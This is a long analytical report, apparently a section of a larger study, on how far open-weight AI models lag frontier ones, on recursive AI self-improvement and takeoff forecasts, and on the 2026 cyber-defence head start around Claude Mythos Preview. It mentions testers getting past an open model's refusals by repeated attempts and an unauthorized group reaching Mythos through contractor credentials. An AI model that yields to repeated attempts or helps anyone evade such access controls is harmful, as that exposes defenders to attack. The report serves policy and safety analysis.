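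Followers may lag further behind in everyday work than on any benchmark. *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, from thezvi's newsletter, treats the benchmark scores of a model like GLM-5.2 as a ceiling on its quality, since almost everything else about it except speed and price will usually be worse. But a follower can matter without matching the leader at everything. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, and that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

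Gaps stated in points or percentages cause more confusion than lags in months. Mint reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found Chinese models trailing American ones by 3% in the autumn of 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. On the LiveBench benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Mozilla also announced a 3% gap in July, in the first edition of its report. But only three of the fifteen models LiveBench ranked were Chinese, and Bloomberg Intelligence warned that such rankings can shift fast. The size of a gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 39 points behind in breaking into software.

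A gap can also change when testers revise their index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 in April, six points behind GPT-5.5. By the start of September, the gap was three points on the figures Mozilla used. Artificial Analysis then moved the index to a different set of tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53 on the new version, according to Tom's Hardware, while the older Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so the lower number doesn't mean the newer model is worse.

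Cloutier and colleagues call it a mistake to measure all models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. When a test gets old, the leader and the follower both score close to the maximum, so they seem equal even if the leader is ahead. The measured gap may then jump when someone introduces a harder test. If a test is new and very hard, older models all score near zero, so it's difficult to say which of them the follower has matched.

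The estimates also assume that whoever uses an open-weight model has enough hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla measured the models on companies' servers. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. Kimi K3's published files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 chips. An August 2025 article on Epoch AI's list found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A company with a data centre may therefore be six months behind while a person with one computer is twelve months behind. That person can rent access to a larger open-weight model, often cheaply. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5.

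Unreleased models affect every figure in the table. Researchers usually count from one release date to another, but a developer has each model for some time before releasing it. The true lag is

measured lag + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release.

Lag measured between public releases understates the real gap when the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. If the leader waits five months and the follower one, a measured lag of four months is really eight. According to AI Central, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it to about forty partners instead of the public. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and it lists such unreleased models as a reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. The estimate by thezvi that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind explicitly excludes Mythos-class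 models.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the followers had narrowed the gap by 2026, when its figure was four to seven months. Earlier, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to estimate an overall lag of four to eight months. Epoch's figure, however, rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the performance gap closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025. The seventeen-benchmark analysis found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

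These results come from different tests and periods, and they don't show a clear trend in the lag. In all of them, followers have stayed months behind the leaders through several generations of models, and well under a year behind on most tests, so they have so far improved at roughly the same pace.

All of the measurements cover leads that have already ended. AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 after four months shows how long Opus 4.6 stayed ahead, but how long a newer model will stay ahead is unknown until another model matches it. AISI makes this reservation about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2's results are weak evidence of whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

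### What shortens a lag and what lengthens it

Distillation saves followers a great deal of work, because collecting a stronger model's answers takes much less effort than discovering how to produce them. According to AI Central, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in an April 2026 memo. In a newsletter, thezvi describes GLM-5.2 as distilled from Claude. Neither the memo nor the newsletter establishes how many months distillation saves.

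Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it set a record for open-weight models in hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This could be because closed models refuse many requests to write attack software, so a company that trains on their answers collects few good examples.

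Published methods and better algorithms also help followers reach a given level of capability with less computation. Epoch's table gives some idea of the reduction. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a quarter of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and it scores 22 points higher. Epoch's more speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took eleven times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of it less than six months later. Followers' own skill also helps. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work, and notes that it has developed the same line of models since 2021.

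The leaders can also use published methods, and they have more chips to run them on. American export controls are meant to preserve that advantage by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. A company that cannot buy the chips may still rent them in a foreign data centre, so the controls can be fully effective only if they also cover rentals. It isn't clear how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained R1 on chips from the American company Nvidia, but AI Central reports that it trained V4 on Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Mint reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese companies' skill at adapting models to available hardware weakens the effect of the restrictions.

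Money may matter as much as chips. Open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla. Lea expects China's AI industry to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 models compete there and companies keep cutting prices. A follower that gives its model away needs investors or a government to pay for its next training run, which a leader can fund from revenue.

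Leaders can also make distillation harder by looking for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, or limiting who may use the strongest versions. Lea lists American regulation and claims about distillation among the obstacles that could still hold Chinese developers back. Defences that reduce the number of users also reduce the leader's revenue.

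### When the leader keeps its models to itself

The lags in the table come from a period when the leading companies regularly sold access to new models. A leader that automated its research might prefer to keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. Followers would then have none of that model's answers to distil. They could still hire the leader's staff, steal from it and do their own research, but benchmarks can't show how much each of these contributes to their present speed.

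Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader that progresses steadily, and copying accounts for half of the follower's progress. If the copying stopped, the follower would make only six months of progress in the next year, and its lag would grow from six months to twelve. If copying accounted for only a tenth, the lag would grow to just over seven months. Both cases are consistent with every estimate above. In either case, the gap in capability would widen further if the leader accelerated.

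If the leader stopped releasing models, outsiders would eventually lose the ability to measure the lag too. Once the follower overtook the leader's last public model, no closed model with a public score would be as good as the follower's, so the usual rule would give no figure. The leader's private models could be years of progress ahead by then.

The restricted release of Mythos Preview was a small step in this direction, but AI Central reports that a group without permission reached the model through a contractor's credentials on the day Anthropic announced it. Hacking is the ability that American developers guard most closely, and Epoch finds a lag of six to seven months there, compared with four months on its general index. This is consistent with the idea that followers fall further behind when they can't copy. But Epoch also found a seven-month lag on assembling furniture, which nobody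 restricts, so the difference may only reflect newer and less familiar tests.

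## Measurements and forecasts of how fast takeoff will be

What a lag of some months is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving. The best-known measure of that speed is METR's, which uses the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months. At a steady rate of doubling,

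leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

With a four-month doubling time, a developer four months behind the leader trails by a factor of two, and one twelve months behind trails by a factor of eight.

| Doubling time | Basis | Factor for a 4-month lag | Factor for a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, December 2024 to February 2026 | 2.3 | 12 |
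| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 4 months | METR's original chart | 2 | 8 |
| 5.5 months | Mozilla's fit for closed models | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 6.3 months | GPT-4 to o1, March 2023 to December 2024 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

The top and bottom rows are calculated from task lengths in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 3.6-month figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At the 3.6-month pace, a follower twelve months behind Astra would manage tasks of about four hours.

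The measurements are much less exact than they look in the table. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. If the top row used the two ends of that interval, a twelve-month lag would correspond to a factor of anywhere from about 6 to 50. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

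It is also unclear what a factor of eight means in practice. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it compared the models with a very small and biased sample of people. The tasks are scored automatically, and none involves working with or against anyone else. A person using a follower's model can also split a week's work into four-hour pieces and check each one, so the follower may lose less than the ratio implies. The ratio matters most when nobody can step in, such as when an AI system runs a long research project by itself.

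*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update, addresses part of this criticism by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore holds for work with checkable answers, but a leader that wants AI to choose its research directions also needs AI that can do work without them.

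### Whether AI is already speeding up its own research

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two interpretations of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the start of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see an improvement in tools, much like the change from machine code to modern programming languages. Both interpretations are consistent with Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research its models did with only broad supervision in August 2026.

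That figure is a share of work, not a speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger, but the slowest remaining step still limits it. At Anthropic, that step is already human code review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

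Estimates of the overall gain vary widely, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Anthropic's researchers put their own gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day has risen about eightfold since 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that pace lasted, a follower twelve months behind would trail by what used to be two years of progress.

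AI does less well when it has to make a discovery within a budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, compared with the roughly 4% expected from $10,000 of human work. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and METR tested only models available by July, but the result suggests that AI could make small improvements cheaply and was poor at making large ones.

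### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Because later discoveries are usually harder to make, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI must help before progress accelerates without more people or chips. In their model, progress accelerates if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

One analysis measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Historical data suggest that a 15% improvement in algorithms adds roughly one point to the index. The analysis also assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 15% better algorithms require 15% more research effort. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, therefore sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point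 more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Even if Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold gain, that is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

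This conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If the 2026 estimate is right and research effort still triples, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain, at about 4% per point, would not. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the coding share was initially.

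An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power used by that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think an acceleration could be limited to work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. In that case, a leader might be years ahead of a follower at writing programs but only months ahead at managing a factory.

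The shortage of chips could also affect how much followers gain from the leader's algorithms. Algorithmic improvements so far have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is a lasting property of the algorithms, a follower with few chips could steal the leader's best methods and gain little from them. But companies may have found such algorithms only because they kept building larger models and looked for methods that suited them. In that case, a leader short of chips might find algorithms that work at a smaller scale, which a follower could also use.

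### What outside measurements show

So far, the leading score on Epoch's index has kept rising by about 14 points a year, so the public record shows no break in the trend. This doesn't rule out a recent speed-up inside a company, because the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a model released today reflects research done months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar case for using the company's own data, arguing that public benchmarks show what models can do but not how much they speed up the development of their successors.

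Some of the internal data suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for real work. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and reality is growing because benchmarks leave out the messiness of actual projects.

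Naam's comparison covers only four months and uses little or no data from Anthropic, which reports the fastest automation but has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The comparison is still good evidence that METR's ratios should not be read as ratios of useful research. If real research ability grows more slowly than the benchmark, a twelve-month lag corresponds to less than an eightfold difference in the work that would drive a takeoff.

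### Forecasts of the takeoff itself

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written to support the scenario AI 2027, is the most detailed forecast of takeoff speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the leader builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This AI does the programming for AI research as well as the best human engineer but 30 times faster, and the company runs 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers. They then estimate how long people alone would need to reach each later milestone with no extra computing power, and how much AI would speed up the work.

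| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Speed-up of research on algorithms | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 |
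| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would require 19 years of human research. That would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times during this step, and their simulation gives a median of about four months. They also allow for bottlenecks. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times faster, but they expect research to go only five times faster, because the company must still wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

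The median forecast is that the leader takes thirteen months to go from superhuman coder to superintelligence. A follower twelve months behind would build its own superhuman coder in March 2028, a month before the leader reached superintelligence. At the fast end of the 80% interval, the leader would reach superintelligence nine months before the follower had a superhuman coder. At the slow end, the two could remain competitors for the rest of the century. The forecast is therefore compatible both with followers still mattering and with their no longer mattering, though the median suggests that a twelve-month lag is too long.

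In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with 0.3 in the simulation. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says research is very unlikely to go from a 2-times speedup to a 100-times speedup within a few years. It describes steady improvement in areas where AI already works, and finds no sign that language models will follow the path of AlphaGo, the program that far surpassed people at a single board game.

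Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced the forecast with a new model of both arrival and takeoff, which the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, plans to update every quarter. In the first update, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Their reasons for the change included METR's revised measurements and results from new models. Mid-2028 is more than a year later than the date assumed in AI 2027, but a later start does not by itself mean a slower takeoff.

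An earlier forecast, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, was slower. According to a summary by snewman, a blogger who doubts that an AI explosion will happen, Davidson's median was 2.9 years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. At the median, a follower twelve months behind would reach the 20% level when the leader was about a third of the way through that period. The follower would be well behind but could still compete for the nearly two years before the leader finished.

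Chan and colleagues argue that takeoff could be fast because full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people now working on the most advanced AI. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that some tentative extrapolations in Chan and colleagues' paper have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations forecast when automation might arrive but not how fast AI would improve afterwards.

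Others doubt that automated AI research would quickly lead to general superintelligence. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. On this view, neither better learning methods nor simulations would make up for the missing data, in the case of simulations partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. If this is right, a lead would depend partly on access to hospitals, factories and offices, where a follower with many customers might learn faster than a leader that kept its best models private.

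In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, even without a self-improvement loop. At that rate, a follower that put AI to work across the sciences a year late would be about ten years behind in technology, measured by the earlier pace of progress.

### Panels of experts

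Most expert forecasts are about when some kind of AI will arrive. Jack Clark of Anthropic, for instance, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. Such forecasts are little help in judging whether laggards will matter, because a developer twelve months behind would be in much the same position whether the leader automated its research in 2028 or 2040, if progress accelerated equally in both cases.

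In a 2025 pilot study, one of a few surveys on takeoff speed, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Tripled growth would mean a thousandfold increase a year instead of the recent tenfold, so a developer twelve months behind would trail by three years of progress at the recent rate. Forethought's 60% chance of that much progress in a year isn't directly comparable, because the survey figures also account for the possibility that AI won't have taken over the research by 2029.

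*The case for AGI by 2030* cites another survey, in which AI experts gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion after AI can do all tasks better than people. They gave a 25% chance that such AI would exist by 2032. The essay notes that in 2023 the experts didn't expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, though it probably already could. That record is a reason to expect such AI earlier than they forecast, but it doesn't show whether they also underestimate the chance of an intelligence explosion afterward.

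Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics and staff of the leading companies were divided over explosive growth. The company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, which is a reason to take them seriously, but their employers benefit from high expectations.

### What would change the estimate

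The following observations would help to settle whether a follower twelve months behind can remain a rival.

| What to watch | Evidence that followers are becoming irrelevant | Evidence that they still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's index | Above about 15% over several successive models | Near 9% or falling |
| Leading score on Epoch's index | Rises much faster than 14 points a year while followers keep their old pace | Stays on the present trend |
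| Lag on unpublished tests | Grows from one generation of models to the next | Stays the same or shrinks, so that followers get their own speed-up soon afterwards |
| Work that needs judgement | AI designs research that experts find useful | Gains remain mostly in coding and mathematics |
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes | Catches up with METR's benchmark figures | Falls further behind them |
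| Computing power | Progress accelerates although the leader adds few chips | Progress slows whenever chips run short |

The 15% figure in the table comes from Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, so crossing it once would mean little. Steady growth in the lag would be stronger evidence, because it would show that followers were taking longer to repeat the leader's progress. A sudden jump in the leading score would be ambiguous, because followers might make the same jump twelve months later.

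Outsiders may see these signs late. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, takeoff lasts thirteen months. If a company released a new model every four months, the public would have about three chances to notice the signs. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require the companies to report how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are growing and how they divide their research spending.

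Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy test that any company could run now by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If twice the researchers would add little without more computing power, a leader's millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and a follower with enough chips could stay close behind.

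## Cyber defence in 2026: what a head start was used for

A leading AI developer's head start gives everyone else some time before a follower's model can do the same damage as the leader's. In computer security, leading developers have for the first time held back an ability so that defenders could use that time. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI followed in September with GPT-6 Astra. The dates and counts from these cases give a rough idea of how long the head start lasted and how much defensive work was done during it.

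### What Mythos Preview could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it later used to test open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three out of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

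Mythos Preview failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. A newer version passed in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts on the company network and three of ten on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

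These simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones because they have no security staff or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in.

### Who could use it, and on what terms

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with an early-access programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Google was included although it develops competing models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

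Members were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to groups that look after the security of open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of this software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

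On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools of this kind, while the programme had reached about 200 organisations.

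Anyone outside Project Glasswing had to wait. The developer Simon Willison was among them, but in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* he called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off because he found the security risks credible. Outsiders benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but only once they install the repaired version.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that the reported number of security flaws found by AI stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025, and that Opus 4.6 then found over 500 in open-source software in early 2026. By 22 May, about 50 partners using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found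 in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI found a similar jump in the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations reported to the public register. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement, though Epoch thinks part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's tally of flaws that its models found in open-source software and that it reported to maintainers. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

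| Date in 2026 | Projects with reported flaws | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 281 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic reported roughly 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed roughly 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

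The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing, or fix it without telling anyone. In June the security company VulnCheck was sceptical of the published record because it found details of only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 public advisories, and the best-known flaw from the launch was missing. By November that flaw was on the list, and the number of advisories and register entries had reached 733.

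Open-source maintainers receive more reports than they have time to handle. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code did much better. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the number of open-source fixes Anthropic had recorded by November. We don't know how serious those flaws were, but the comparison suggests that having staff with the authority to change the code mattered more than using the strongest model.

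Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws to maintainers because it lacks the capacity. Based on its figures, there could be as many as 4,100 of these, though some may be duplicates. A stolen list of them would be very useful to attackers, so until Anthropic reports the flaws, part of the defenders' advantage depends on its own security. An unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview itself on the day of the announcement.

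### OpenAI's staged access

OpenAI withheld less. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for hacking in its safety framework. It said only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

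Anthropic has moved towards the same arrangement. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, declines risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser limits for vetted organisations. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

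Staged access of this kind lets a developer earn money from a model while withholding part of it, but it works only if the safeguards hold. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos Preview. It must have become more confident in its own safeguards since then.

### When followers caught up

A head start ends when people no developer has vetted can get the same ability. A rival company reaching it doesn't necessarily end the head start, because that company can still refuse requests and close accounts. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's company-network attack, so Anthropic's lead over other American developers was very short. Open-weight models matter more to when a head start ends, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. AISI needed only a few repeated attempts to get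 past the refusals of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In July the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due by the 27th. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed the company-network attack in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6 and well short of the 22 that Mythos Preview averaged in April. On a test of turning 41 known flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so about half the time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but K3 did not turn its vulnerability research into a proven attack.

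Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. A follower thus copied the leaders' method on a much smaller scale. On 30 September, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos-class models in hacking and had weak safeguards.

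Epoch AI's estimate, in Barry's analysis, doesn't fit well with that finding. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, it matched the models of January or February, not Mythos Preview. The two organisations may have tested different skills. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so it has reasons to stress the danger. Estimates of the head start therefore depend on which evidence one accepts.

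| What ends the head start | Date the weights become public | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 completes the company-network attack once in ten attempts | 27 July, as planned | Under 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 matches Mythos-class models, according to Anthropic | About 28 August, as planned | Nearly 5 months |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview after the lag that Epoch AI measured | October or early November | 6 to 7 months |

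The Kimi K3 date is too early, because that model could do only part of what Mythos Preview could. A head start of five to seven months is more reasonable. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was slightly longer. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models in six to twelve months. If its later judgement of GLM-5.3 is right, anyone was able to download such a model less than three months after that forecast.

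Followers were close behind the leader again by the end of the year. In November, the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, while an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners completed 81%, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. t3n's *Hacking-Skills* (2026) identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

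In another test that month, two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, matched or beat five closed ones at finding flaws planted in web applications. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, so the test included no Anthropic model and provides little evidence about the strongest restricted models. A security company ran the test using its own attack software.

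### Whether the time was long enough

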